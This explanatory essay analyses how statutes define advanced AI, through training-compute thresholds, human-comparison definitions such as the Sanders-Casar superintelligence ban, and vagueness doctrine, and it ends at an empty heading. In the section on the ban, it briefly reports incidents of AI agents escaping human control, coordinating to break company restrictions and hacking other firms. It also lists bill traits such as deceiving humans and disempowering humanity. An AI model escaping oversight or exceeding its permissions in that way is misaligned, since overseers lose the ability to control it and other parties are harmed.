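# Defining Advanced AI in Law versus Regulating Specific Harms

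## How a law decides which AI it covers

The European Union and three American states have passed laws aimed at the most capable AI models, and members of the US Congress have proposed several more. The sponsors are concerned about large harms, such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon or a developer losing the ability to shut down its own model. Few people want these laws to cover simple tools like spam filters. A legislature therefore has to define which AI it means to cover, in words that a company can apply to its own models today and a court can apply years later.

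Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that roughly matches humans across most cognitive tasks, and superintelligence is AI that far exceeds them. Both terms are poorly suited to legal definitions because neither has an agreed test. Drafters can still try to define the technology, either by comparing it with people or by using something easier to measure. Or they can name the harms the law should prevent and pay less attention to what kind of AI causes them.

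### The parts of a statute

Most regulatory statutes have four parts. The trigger is the test for whether the law's duties apply to a given system or company. The duty is what a covered party must or must not do. The standard of compliance is how well the party must do it. The enforcement provisions set out who checks compliance and what the penalties are for violations.

A speed limit of 55 miles per hour and a ban on reckless driving have the same trigger, driving a vehicle on a public road, and loosely the same duty, to drive safely. They differ in the standard of compliance. A driver complies with the limit by going no faster than 55, and with the ban by not disregarding an obvious danger to other people. A court decides afterwards whether the driver disregarded such a danger, based on the weather, the traffic and the condition of the brakes. Enforcement usually differs too, with a fine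 for speeding and possibly jail for recklessness.

Laws on advanced AI have the same four parts, but their triggers use two terms from AI development. Developers train a modern model by running additions and multiplications that gradually adjust the model's internal numbers until it predicts its training data well. The total number of these operations is the training compute. It is written as a power of ten, so 10^26 is a one followed by 26 zeros. A chip that performs 10^15 operations a second would take about 3,000 years to perform that many, and 50,000 such chips running continuously would take a little over three weeks. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time. The models that fit this description change every few months, and several laws define the term more precisely with a compute figure, which a developer can estimate before anyone knows what the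 model can do.

California's frontier law, SB 53, covers developers that train a model with more than 10^26 operations, and places heavier duties on those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. According to *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, a comparison by the Future of Privacy Forum, a Washington think tank on data policy, these large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. All covered developers must publish a report with each new model and disclose critical safety incidents within 15 days. A violation can cost up to $1 million. The standard of compliance is partly numerical, as with the 15-day deadline, and partly a matter of judgement, as with the adequacy of a safety framework.

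The effect of vague wording depends on where in the law it appears. A company that is unsure how thorough its framework must be at least knows that the law covers it, and can ask the regulator. If the vague part is the trigger, which determines whether the law applies, a company may do nothing or may spend heavily on duties it never had. A vague trigger also makes the regulator's job harder, because it has to win a dispute over whether the law applies before it can address safety.

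### Rules, standards and poor proxies

Lawyers call a speed limit a rule and a ban on reckless driving a standard. In *Rules Versus Standards* (1992), the economist and law professor Louis Kaplow distinguished the two by timing. Lawmakers decide what a rule permits before anyone acts, while a court or agency decides what a standard permits afterward. A rule therefore takes more work to write, but a standard takes more work each time someone applies it, including a judge hearing a case or a driver deciding how fast to go. Rules are therefore more efficient when the same situation recurs often, and standards when cases are rare and differ from one another.

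Frontier AI looks like the second sort of case, because there are few developers and their models change from year to year. Kaplow's reasoning would therefore favour standards, but it suits the law's duties better than the trigger that decides who is covered. Every developer, including the many that the law won't cover, has to work out whether it applies before starting a training run, and a numerical threshold lets them do that in an afternoon.

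A simple numerical limit fits its purpose badly. A speed limit of 55 is over-inclusive because it covers cases its purpose does not require, such as a careful driver doing 60 on an empty road at noon. It is also under-inclusive because it misses a driver doing 50 in thick fog. Kaplow cautions that people tend to compare simple rules with complicated standards, and then blame the bad fit on the use of a rule rather than on its simplicity. A legislature could set lower limits for fog, night and heavy lorries, which would make the rule fit better but harder to write and learn.

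A legal definition's fit with its purpose also gets worse as technology changes. LawAI's *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance*, a literature review from a legal research institute, uses the term "governance misspecification" for a law whose defined object stops tracking the law's goal. One example is the American export control on "high-performance computers" in the 1990s. Officials wanted to keep serious computing power from adversaries, and they initially set the threshold at 195 million theoretical operations per second. Ordinary progress in chips overtook that figure. The government revised it six times within a decade, but the controls still became less and less effective, even though the threshold was always clear.

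### Why a crime needs clearer words than a report

How vague a law can be depends on the penalty for breaking it. Under the US Constitution, a criminal statute is void if ordinary people have to guess at its meaning, or if it leaves the police to decide case by case what the crime is. For example, from the end of 1995 Montana had no numerical daytime speed limit for cars and only required drivers to go at a reasonable speed for the conditions. An officer ticketed Rudy Stanko for driving 85 mph, but at trial gave no opinion on what speed would have been lawful. In *State v. Stanko* (1998), the Montana Supreme Court held the provision unconstitutionally vague. The legislature restored a numerical limit the next year.

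Courts tolerate vaguer wording in business regulation with civil penalties than in criminal statutes. The US Supreme Court explained in *Village of Hoffman Estates v. Flipside* (1982) that the consequences of a mistake are less severe, and that a business can be expected to look up the law, and perhaps ask the agency, before it acts. The court added that a statute can be worded more loosely if it punishes only people with a guilty state of mind. So a law requiring incident reports can use a phrase that would be risky in a statute carrying a prison term.

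The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, would ban superintelligent AI and any system with a "superintelligence precursor characteristic", meaning one that "could lead to" superintelligence. The bill lists six such characteristics, the first being the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), an opinion piece in a libertarian magazine, notes that the bill's criminal penalties cover reckless as well as intentional violations. It also quotes the sponsors' claim in a press release that today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI", and concludes that the bill would outlaw systems already in use.

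The article gives the press release too much weight, since a court would start with the text of the statute. But the text provides no measure for "greatly accelerate," and recklessness ordinarily means going ahead despite a known risk. A developer that released a model it suspected might qualify would have reason to worry about prosecution, with no way to settle the question beforehand.

### The older trouble with "artificial intelligence"

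Lawmakers struggled to define "artificial intelligence" before anyone tried to legislate about superintelligence. Bryan Casey and Mark Lemley argued in *You Might Be a Robot* (2020) that the right definition may not exist. In their reading, California's statute on social media bots uses a definition so broad that it could cover people who post with the help of a phone, while federal vehicle safety standards are too narrow because they assume that every driver is human. They advise lawmakers to "regulate verbs, not nouns", for example by prohibiting dangerous driving whether the driver is a person or a machine. Where a law needs a definition, they would have regulators write it and expect it to be temporary.

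In *Defining the scope of AI regulations* (2023), Jonas Schuett argues that lawmakers should not use the term "AI" to define what a law covers. He lists requirements for a legal definition, including that it fit the law's purpose, be precise, and be usable by the people who have to apply it, and finds that existing definitions of AI fail the most important ones. He proposes that lawmakers instead start from the risks they want to reduce and define only the main sources of those risks, which may be particular technical methods, applications or capabilities.

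The drafting of the EU's AI Act supports both papers. The European Commission's 2021 proposal defined AI with a list of techniques that included statistical approaches and methods of search and optimisation, so it covered a good deal of ordinary software. The final text of 2024 replaced the list with a test of whether a system "infers" from its inputs how to produce its outputs. In February 2025 the Commission published guidelines explaining which systems this test excludes.

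Krafft and colleagues, cited by LawAI, found that AI researchers tend to favour definitions based on technical function, while policymakers more often use definitions based on human-like performance. The difference matters in court because judges in many jurisdictions read statutory terms by their ordinary meaning, as LawAI notes, and might not give an undefined phrase such as "frontier AI" the meaning that experts had in mind.

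The advice to regulate "verbs, not nouns", meaning conduct rather than kinds of technology, is good when a court can review the conduct afterward. It is harder to follow in a law meant to apply before a dangerous model exists. The conduct to regulate at that stage is training, so the law still has to define which models may not be trained.

### Four definitions and an alternative

Current laws and proposals define advanced AI in several ways. The most direct is comparison with humans. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of the bill, describes systems that "match or exceed human cognitive performance" in many fields, or that somebody could easily modify to do so. A second method is a threshold for training compute, which relies on the rough link between the resources that go into a model and what it can do. A third is based on the company, usually its revenue.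 The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, a discussion draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released in June 2026, would count a company as a frontier developer only if its gross revenue exceeded $50 million.

The remaining method is to list dangerous capabilities. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that, besides faster AI research, the precursor traits in the Sanders-Casar bill include the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons and the capacity to deceive humans. A White House executive order of June 2026 also uses capability, defining "covered frontier models" by classified benchmarks, according to *AI Washington Report* (2026), a newsletter from the law firm Mintz. The secrecy is easier to defend because the order's framework is voluntary. A company facing a penalty would have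 a strong complaint if it could not look up the test.

A law could instead target the harm directly. For example, a statute could forbid anyone to release an AI system that gives serious help to a person building a biological weapon, without mentioning compute, revenue or human performance. Homicide law works this way and doesn't need a definition of "weapon". Such a rule does not go out of date when chips improve, and it covers any model that gives the forbidden help, however small. But a rule that applies only after the damage may come too late, and one that applies beforehand requires someone to predict what a model will do. Without some other trigger, every developer would have to make that prediction, including a student working on a laptop.

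This is why most laws combine a definition of the AI they cover with a named harm. In the California, New York and Illinois statutes, compute and revenue determine which developers have duties, and a harm clause, which states the harm the law is meant to prevent, determines what those developers must assess and report. Some proposals also require developers to show that a model is safe before releasing it. Even the Sanders-Casar bill, which appears only to define a technology, names a harm in the second branch of its definition, which covers systems able to "plan and execute the disempowerment of humanity". The two approaches therefore differ in emphasis, and the difference shows mainly in doubtful cases, such as a modest model with one dangerous skill or a huge model with none.

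### Where the main laws and proposals stand

An enacted law binds people. An introduced bill has a number and a committee but no legal force, and a discussion draft is a text circulated for comment. They can be hard to tell apart. The Obernolte-Trahan draft of 2 June contains the usual line about members who "introduced the following bill", although nobody had introduced it. The label "discussion draft" at the top and the blank where a bill number would go show that it is a draft.

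Obernolte's next text, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), did become a bill. It was printed on 22 July and entered the House the next day as H.R. 9925. The legislative database LegiScan, in its entry *FRONTIER Act* (2026), listed it as pending before the Energy and Commerce Committee. In mid-September, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that none of those eleven bills had reached the House floor. In the Senate, Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal were pressing for a vote on their AI bill that month, according to *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026). Two weeks later, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that negotiations on AI safety had stalled without producing a bill.

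By 22 October, the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) counted all three state laws as enacted, though Illinois's SB 315 was still waiting for the governor's signature when the Future of Privacy Forum wrote its comparison. As of December 2026, none of the federal proposals in the table is law, and the introduced bills lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Their sponsors would then have to reintroduce them, possibly with different wording. Casar has already spoken of a narrower bill for the new Congress, aimed only at AI that builds better AI.

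| Instrument | Status, December 2026 | Trigger |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Enacted; in force since 1 August 2024, with duties for general-purpose models since 2 August 2025 | For the strictest model duties: a general-purpose model "with systemic risk", presumed above 10^25 operations; the Commission can also designate models |
| California SB 53 | Enacted; signed September 2025, in effect since 1 January 2026 | Training a model with more than 10^26 operations; heavier duties above $500 million in revenue |
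| New York RAISE Act | Enacted; signed December 2025, takes effect 1 January 2027 | More than 10^26 operations; revenue test for "large" developers |
| Illinois SB 315 | Enacted between June and October 2026 | More than 10^26 operations; revenue test for "large" developers |
| *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (S. 2938) | Bill; introduced in the Senate 29 September 2025 | More than 10^26 operations |
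| Great American Artificial Intelligence Act | Discussion draft of 2 June 2026 | More than 10^26 operations and gross revenue above $50 million |
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Bill; introduced in the House 23 July 2026 | Being a "frontier developer" |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (S. 5493) | Bill; introduced September 2026 | Matching or exceeding humans across a broad range of tasks, being able to disempower humanity, or showing any one precursor trait |

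## Defining AGI and superintelligence by comparison with humans

A human-comparison definition covers AI systems that match or exceed human performance. Legislators like it because most people describe the danger as a machine that can outthink them. It also seems to need no updating, since the comparison with people stays the same while chips and training methods change. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act relies on this kind of definition more than any other current proposal, because it would imprison people for building a system that meets the definition.

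### What the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would do

Sanders and Casar announced the bill on 3 September 2026 but did not release its text until 23 September, so early coverage, such as Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), relied on a short summary. The sponsors' press release, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders), justified the bill by citing recent incidents in which AI systems at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta escaped human control and hacked into other companies.

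The bill would permanently ban developing or deploying superintelligence and would also impose a temporary pause. Reason reports that for systems with one of the "precursor" traits, the ban would also cover possessing them, funding them, or using them even inside the company that made them.

The pause would apply to "advanced" AI. The sponsors' section-by-section summary sets the threshold at 10^25 or more training operations, according to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026). Work on such systems would stop immediately and could resume once a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had issued rules. Any company building or selling advanced AI would then need a charter from the department. Companies would also have to submit plans before development and get final approval before releasing a system to the public, according to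 Roll Call.

The department would be part of the cabinet and take advice from a board of AI experts. It would monitor frontier systems throughout their lifecycle and supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities. It would also supervise the destruction of any superintelligence, which assumes that someone can recognise one.

A person who violated the ban or the pause could go to prison for up to 20 years, which Sanders and Casar compare to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. A company would face the "corporate death penalty", which usually means the government dissolves a company or takes away its right to do business. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, says the bill is unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress, although several employees of leading AI companies endorsed it.

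### How high the bill sets the bar

The definition has two parts. In the summary of 3 September, the first part covers systems that "match or exceed human cognitive performance and capabilities" across "a broad range of ...", and systems that someone could easily modify to reach that level. The second part covers systems able to disempower humanity and raises separate questions about the seizure of power.

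Accounts of the 23 September text describe a higher threshold. Stan refers to a system that beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, Cappelletti to one that exceeds human cognitive ability, and Roll Call to one that exceeds human cognition across domains. One reporter might have dropped the word "match" to save space, but all three omit it. If the text does require a system to exceed humans, one that only equals them falls outside the first limb. Stan's "most" also means more than half of the domains, whereas "a broad range" might mean far fewer. A prosecution would depend on the exact wording of S. 5493, and a defence lawyer would rely heavily on either change.

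The lower bar would also conflict with the bill's title, since AI that only equals people is usually called AGI. Guy Zidkia, the head of an AI company, gave Giella (2026) a far more demanding definition of superintelligence in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*: intelligence that surpasses "the best human minds across virtually every field". A system as good as a competent office worker at most desk jobs would fall far short of Zidkia's definition, but building it could already be a crime under the September summary.

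U.S. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal had defined the same word a year earlier, in the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (S. 2938). Their bill requires that the AI can operate autonomously for long periods in open-ended environments, matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across most domains, and can potentially modify itself to get around human control. (Congress Docket, a website that summarises legislation, describes the second condition as "superhuman" performance, which is a different test.) The added conditions bring the definition closer to what worries both pairs of sponsors. A system that answers one question at a time and then stops might match people at many tasks, but it would not operate autonomously for long.

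S. 2938 also uses the definition for a much less demanding purpose. Its duties apply to developers whose systems took more than 10^26 operations to train, whether or not those systems are superintelligent. The bill uses the term in its instructions to the Department of Energy, which would help Congress determine whether AI systems could reach superintelligence and draft options for preventing or managing it, including nationalisation. A government testing programme can start with a loose definition and refine it in each annual report, but a developer under a criminal ban would need to know before a training run whether it was legal.

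The executive branch has meanwhile made the ordinary meaning of "superintelligence" even less useful. On 29 September President Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "superintelligence" in their own usage. Dickey, in *AI by any other name?*, notes that the order leaves existing legal definitions unchanged for now, and Giella found in December that some agencies were still using the old term. A law or contract that left "superintelligence" undefined could now cover a spam filter under one official usage, but a bill with its own definition is fairly safe because a court applies the statutory definition first.

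### Which humans, which tasks, and who measures

The first problem with "human cognitive performance" as a benchmark is that it varies enormously between people. Mathematicians failed for 167 years to settle the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof found with the company's model Claude. Claude did better on that task than everyone who had tried before, but Alpöge guided the approach, so it's arguable whether Claude exceeded human performance or the two did so together.

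In the same month, the research group Epoch AI published *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), which graded six recent models on tasks from Epoch's own work. No model met the standard that Epoch expects of its employees on any task. The models relied on first attempts and had trouble picking out the key findings. Two Claude models did reach the level of a contractor at analysing a data centre. Even within one organisation and on one task, then, whether AI matches "human" performance depends on whether it is compared with an employee or a contractor.

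The first limb probably covers ordinary commercial models already if the comparison is with the average adult, who can't write a working program or translate a contract, but it may cover nothing yet if the comparison is with the best specialist in each field. Patent law has dealt with a similar difficulty by requiring that an invention not be obvious to "a person having ordinary skill in the art", an imaginary worker in the relevant field. Courts hear evidence about how much such a worker would know. A drafter could borrow that standard, but would have to specify it in the statute.

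The phrase "domains or tasks" lets a prosecutor choose whichever count is more convenient. A domain, such as law or mathematics, is large and has unclear boundaries, while a task can be as small as adding two numbers, so the count depends heavily on which one a court uses. A program that translates among 100 languages can perform 9,900 different translations, counting each direction separately, and no human could manage more than a small fraction of them. This program exceeds human performance in thousands of tasks but only one domain. The phrase "a broad range" also gives no total against which to measure breadth.

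A system **"exhibits"** a capability only under some set of conditions, and small changes in those conditions can change the result a lot. ARC-AGI-3, for example, is a reasoning test made up of interactive environments, all of which humans could solve when it launched. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) quotes ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test, as reporting that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with a test setup adapted for OpenAI's models and 70.3% with the standard setup. In court, a prosecutor would cite the higher score, while the company would cite the lower one. The sponsors' summary makes the new department responsible for monitoring systems but doesn't specify a test for deciding whether a system exhibits a capability.

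These results also show how uneven current models are. A model may be far better than people at proofs but worse than a new employee at noticing which finding matters. The bill's first limb contains no rule for combining these strengths and weaknesses. A court could average them, so that a very high score in mathematics would offset a good deal of poor performance elsewhere. It could require human-level performance in every domain it considers, so that falling short in one would exempt the system. Or it could count the domains in which the system outperforms people, which again raises the question of what counts as a domain.

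The performance test also does not measure the danger that the sponsors describe. Their press release is about machines that humans cannot control. Its main example is from July 2026, when more than 1,000 OpenAI agents got onto the internet and coordinated to break the company's restrictions, yet the sponsors still say nobody has built superintelligence. A system can evidently break its restrictions while remaining worse than humans at many tasks, and it may still follow instructions even if it widely outperforms them.

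### Attempts at a measurable definition

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) defines the term as any intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". This handles uneven abilities better than the bill does, because a system with several serious weaknesses plainly doesn't exceed humans in "virtually all" domains. If Congress adopted Bostrom's wording, the ban would almost certainly not cover current models. But developers would still have no way to tell when they were getting close, because Bostrom needed a concept to reason about rather than a test, and so didn't quantify "greatly" or list the domains "of interest".

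*Levels of AGI* (2023), by Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, separates how well a system performs from how general it is, and grades performance against people who have the skill in question. A test of English writing, for example, compares the system with adults who are literate and fluent in English. "Emerging" systems equal or slightly beat an unskilled person. "Competent" systems reach at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults, "expert" systems the 90th, and "virtuoso" systems the 99th. "Superhuman" systems outperform everyone. The chess program Stockfish is superhuman but narrow, and the paper reserves the term "artificial superintelligence" for a system that is both superhuman and general. The paper rated ChatGPT as emerging AGI.

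On this scale, a law against AI that "matches" skilled workers begins at the competent level, three steps below what Morris and colleagues call superintelligence. A court could work with their percentiles and their comparison group, because either side could call witnesses to say how a skilled adult performs on a given task. But they don't provide a fixed set of tasks. They treat an AGI benchmark as something researchers would have to keep extending, which makes sense in science but would be awkward in a criminal prosecution.

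*A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks and a large group of co-authors including Yoshua Bengio, defines AGI as AI that can match or exceed the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It scores AI systems on ten broad abilities, each worth a tenth of the total. The abilities come from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, the model of human intelligence behind many modern IQ tests. Each breaks down into narrower abilities with their own test questions. A system that scores 100% counts as AGI under this definition.

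| Ability (10 points each) | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

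OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 and GPT-5 in August 2025, and it has since released much stronger models, so the totals are out of date as a measure of AI. They are still useful for testing how a statutory definition might be interpreted. Suppose a court had to use GPT-5's scores to decide whether the model matched humans in "most domains". GPT-5 earned full marks in two of the ten domains, which is clearly not most. If half marks are enough to count as a match, it matched humans in exactly five, and lawyers would argue about whether half is "most". Its total score was above the midpoint. But it scored zero for storing long-term memories, which Hendrycks and colleagues regard as a crippling defect, like amnesia in a person, however high the other scores are.

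The scoring also has a ceiling. GPT-5 already had all ten points for mathematics, so a model that could prove the Riemann hypothesis wouldn't score any higher in that subject. A law could therefore use the scale to prohibit AI that matches a well-educated adult, but not to single out AI that exceeds one. A defendant could also reasonably challenge the equal weights by asking why speed should count as much as reasoning in a statute about human extinction.

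Courts use scored tests of cognitive ability. Florida once refused to hear further evidence of intellectual disability from a death-row prisoner who had scored above 70 on an IQ test. In *Hall v. Florida* (2014), the US Supreme Court rejected this strict cutoff because it ignored the test's margin of error. The same objection would apply to a cutoff score for AI, and the scores would be less reliable. Psychologists calibrate IQ tests on large samples of people over many years, whereas AI developers can train a model on questions like those in the test, or leave out one ability to lower its total score. For example, a company could keep its model under 100% on the Hendrycks scale by not giving it long-term memory.

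For a court to apply a human comparison confidently, the statute would have to specify the comparison group, the tasks, the pass mark, the test conditions and the tester. The September summary specifies none of these, so a judge would have to admit expert witnesses for each side and let the jury choose between them. Courts ordinarily settle lawsuits about defective products this way, but it gives no guidance to a company that has to decide beforehand whether it can lawfully start training.

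### The AGI clause in the Microsoft-OpenAI contract

Microsoft and OpenAI have already tried to make legal rights depend on AGI, though in a commercial contract rather than a criminal law. Microsoft began investing in OpenAI in 2019 and received a licence to its technology that excluded AGI. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This definition at least suggests a way to weigh tasks against each other, since governments publish statistics on jobs and wages. But OpenAI's board had the power to decide when the company had built AGI, so one party to the contract could decide when the other's rights would end.

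The Information reported in December 2024 that OpenAI and Microsoft had agreed the year before that OpenAI would reach AGI when its systems could generate about $100 billion in profits for its early investors. This test is much easier to apply than the definition in OpenAI's charter, but it measures commercial success rather than capability. A popular video generator might pass, while a system that could run a country would fail if OpenAI had no way of making money from it.

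In October 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any claim by OpenAI that it had reached AGI. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models and products would last through 2032 either way, and would cover models built after AGI. In April 2026 the companies amended the agreement again and, after seven years, replaced the concept of AGI with fixed dates. OpenAI's payments to Microsoft now run through 2030, up to a cap, regardless of OpenAI's technical progress. Microsoft's licence still runs through 2032 but is no longer exclusive.

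Congress couldn't do quite the same, because a date doesn't identify a dangerous system, but it could still borrow the expert panel. If the panel ruled on a planned system before training began, the developer wouldn't have to guess whether the system met the definition. A later ruling wouldn't help a developer already facing trial.

### Vagueness and a 20-year sentence

Supporters of a ban reply that the law deals with unclear words every day. In a post on a possible AGI ban, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who writes as TsviBT, asked whether fuzzy definitions are really a problem when "the legal system uses fuzzy definitions all the time". Courts send people to prison in cases that depend on the meaning of negligence or reasonable force, although no statute defines either with a number.

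Katalina Hernandez (2025), in *The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome (a lawyer’s take)*, replied on the forum LessWrong that society can absorb a court's mistake about whether a killing was murder or manslaughter, but not one about a system that might end civilisation. She was mainly criticising a different kind of definition, which bans any AI that could lead to human extinction. Nobody can apply a rule that depends on that outcome until it is too late. But she extends the argument to vague terms in general. Courts settle what these terms mean only after the event, and in the meantime companies' lawyers advise their clients on how to stay inside the grey area. She compares this to tax avoidance, where a multinational might legally avoid 80% of the tax the law was meant to collect.

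Hernandez's reply is persuasive, and there is another reason to doubt the analogy with negligence. "Negligence" is a workable term because courts have decided an enormous number of negligence cases, so a lawyer can tell a client how similar facts came out. "Superintelligence" would start with no cases, and few would follow, since only a handful of companies could ever be defendants. In Benson-Tilsen's favor, a vague definition backed by a long prison term might keep cautious companies well away from anything it could cover, and someone who thinks the technology could kill everyone will not mind if the law also deters some harmless projects.

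Hernandez cites nuclear weapons rules as a model of clarity, with thresholds that include 8 kilograms of plutonium, 25 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, and missiles that can carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres. She overstates their legal status by calling them treaty bans. The International Atomic Energy Agency uses the plutonium and uranium quantities to plan inspections, and the missile figures come from an export-control arrangement that is not a treaty. Her point about clarity still holds, because an inspector can weigh plutonium. The Sanders-Casar bill takes its prison term from nuclear law but has no comparable measurable threshold. Benson-Tilsen thanked Hernandez for her reply and suggested that somebody fund legal experts to work out a viable ban.

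Hernandez also expected any ban to follow the EU AI Act's approach to prohibited uses, with fines that a rich company can treat as a cost of doing business. The Sanders-Casar bill avoids that weakness because it includes prison sentences for individuals, but those sentences subject it to the stricter vagueness test for criminal statutes, which Montana's speed law failed.

The doctrine does leave room for matters of degree. In *Nash v. United States* (1913), Justice Holmes rejected a vagueness challenge to criminal prosecutions under the Sherman Act, the main antitrust law, and observed that often "a man's fate depends on his estimating rightly" how a jury will later judge a question of degree. The modern limit is clearest in *Johnson v. United States* (2015). A federal law imposed at least 15 years in prison on certain repeat offenders, and one clause counted any earlier crime that presented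 "a serious potential risk" of injury. Judges had to imagine the ordinary version of the crime, estimate how risky it was, and decide how much risk was enough. The Supreme Court struck the clause down, but said it did not doubt the constitutionality of laws that apply a standard such as "substantial risk" to what a defendant actually did.

The first part of the Sanders-Casar definition falls between these cases. Having a real system to test would help prosecutors, but the jury would have to compare it with an imagined human on an unlisted set of tasks and decide how many wins were enough. That looks much like the exercise that failed in *Johnson*. *Colautti v. Franklin* (1979) is also a difficult precedent for the government. Pennsylvania had exposed doctors to criminal liability under a rule that depended on whether a fetus "may be viable". The Court held the rule void, partly because experts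 were likely to disagree about viability and a doctor could be convicted despite acting in good faith.

The bill protects people acting in good faith better than Pennsylvania's law does, because its criminal penalties require at least recklessness. That protects an engineer who never considered the question. It gives less protection to an engineer who has read the bill and worries about it, because the recklessness requirement doesn't clarify the word "superintelligence".

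A developer whose system outperformed leading experts at practically everything would probably lose a vagueness challenge, because courts are reluctant to hear one from a defendant whose conduct the law clearly covers. The vagueness doctrine matters when it is unclear whether the law covers a system, as it is for the commercial models on sale at the end of 2026.

A court might also save the definition by narrowing it. In *Skilling v. United States* (2010), the Supreme Court considered a federal fraud law that made it a crime to deprive others of "honest services", with a maximum sentence of 20 years. The Court upheld the law by reading it to cover only bribes and kickbacks, which everyone agreed were at its core. A court could likewise read the first limb to cover only systems that surpass the best humans in nearly every field, much as Bostrom does. Today's models would then be lawful under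 that limb, and so would the next few generations if they kept any serious weakness. To stop developers early, the sponsors would have to rely on the list of precursor traits, which has its own vagueness problems, and on the pause, which begins at 10^25 operations.

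## Using training compute as the legal line

The pause in the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would start at 10^25 training operations, a figure that a developer can check without an expert on human cognition. The state frontier laws and the strictest tier of the EU AI Act also use training compute as a trigger. Critics mostly object that these thresholds increasingly fall in the wrong place, and rarely that they are vague.

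### Why legislators count operations

Compute became a legal test because it used to predict capability well. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and colleagues trained language models of many sizes and measured each one's loss, a score for how badly a model predicts the next piece of text. Loss fell smoothly as compute grew, by about a tenth for every tenfold increase. Anyone who knew the size of a training run could therefore guess roughly how good the model would be, but not which skills it would have.

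Compute is also easy to estimate before training begins. A developer knows how many chips it has reserved, for how long, and roughly how fast they will run, and can multiply these together. Developers can't run a capability test until there is a model to test.

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies to report training runs above 10^26 operations, more than any publicly known model had then used. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, the threshold was 10^23. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but California adopted the 10^26 threshold later that year, when Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53. In September 2024 he had vetoed SB 1047, a stricter bill with the same threshold, partly because he thought smaller models might be just as dangerous. EU negotiators agreed on a threshold of 10^25 in December 2023, when outside estimates put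 GPT-4's training compute at about twice that.

### Estimating a training run

The usual estimate of a language model's training compute is 6ND, where N is the number of parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) and D is the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the training data. For each token, the model multiplies every parameter by some value and adds up the results, which takes two operations per parameter. The training program then works backwards through the model to calculate how to change each parameter, which takes about four more.

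For a model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens:

C = 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25

Meta's Llama 3.1, released in July 2024, was about the size of the example model, and Meta put its training compute at 3.8 × 10^25 operations. The example model is well over the EU line but only about a third of the way to the American line of 10^26. It would reach the American line if it were trained on about 42 trillion tokens, and it would stay under the EU line only if training stopped at about 4 trillion.

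N in the formula should be the number of parameters used for each token, because the laws count operations that actually took place. In many recent models, this number is smaller than the total, because a "mixture of experts" design passes each token through only some of the parameters. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion for any one token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. Using 37 billion gives an estimate of 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a third of the EU line. Using all 671 billion would give 6 × 10^25, six times the line.

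The formula also doesn't fit reinforcement learning well. In this later stage of training, the model attempts problems and is rewarded for successful attempts. It may write many answers for each one it learns from, so the developer needs its own logs to work out the total compute.

The operation count also depends on the precision of the arithmetic. Chips run faster on 8-bit numbers than on more exact 16-bit ones. Vladimir Nesov, commenting on *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong thread, puts the difference at 4.4 times on Nvidia's Rubin chips. California's law counts every operation equally, so two developers who rent the same chips for the same time can end up on opposite sides of the line if one trains with 8-bit numbers and the other with 16-bit.

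### What goes into the total

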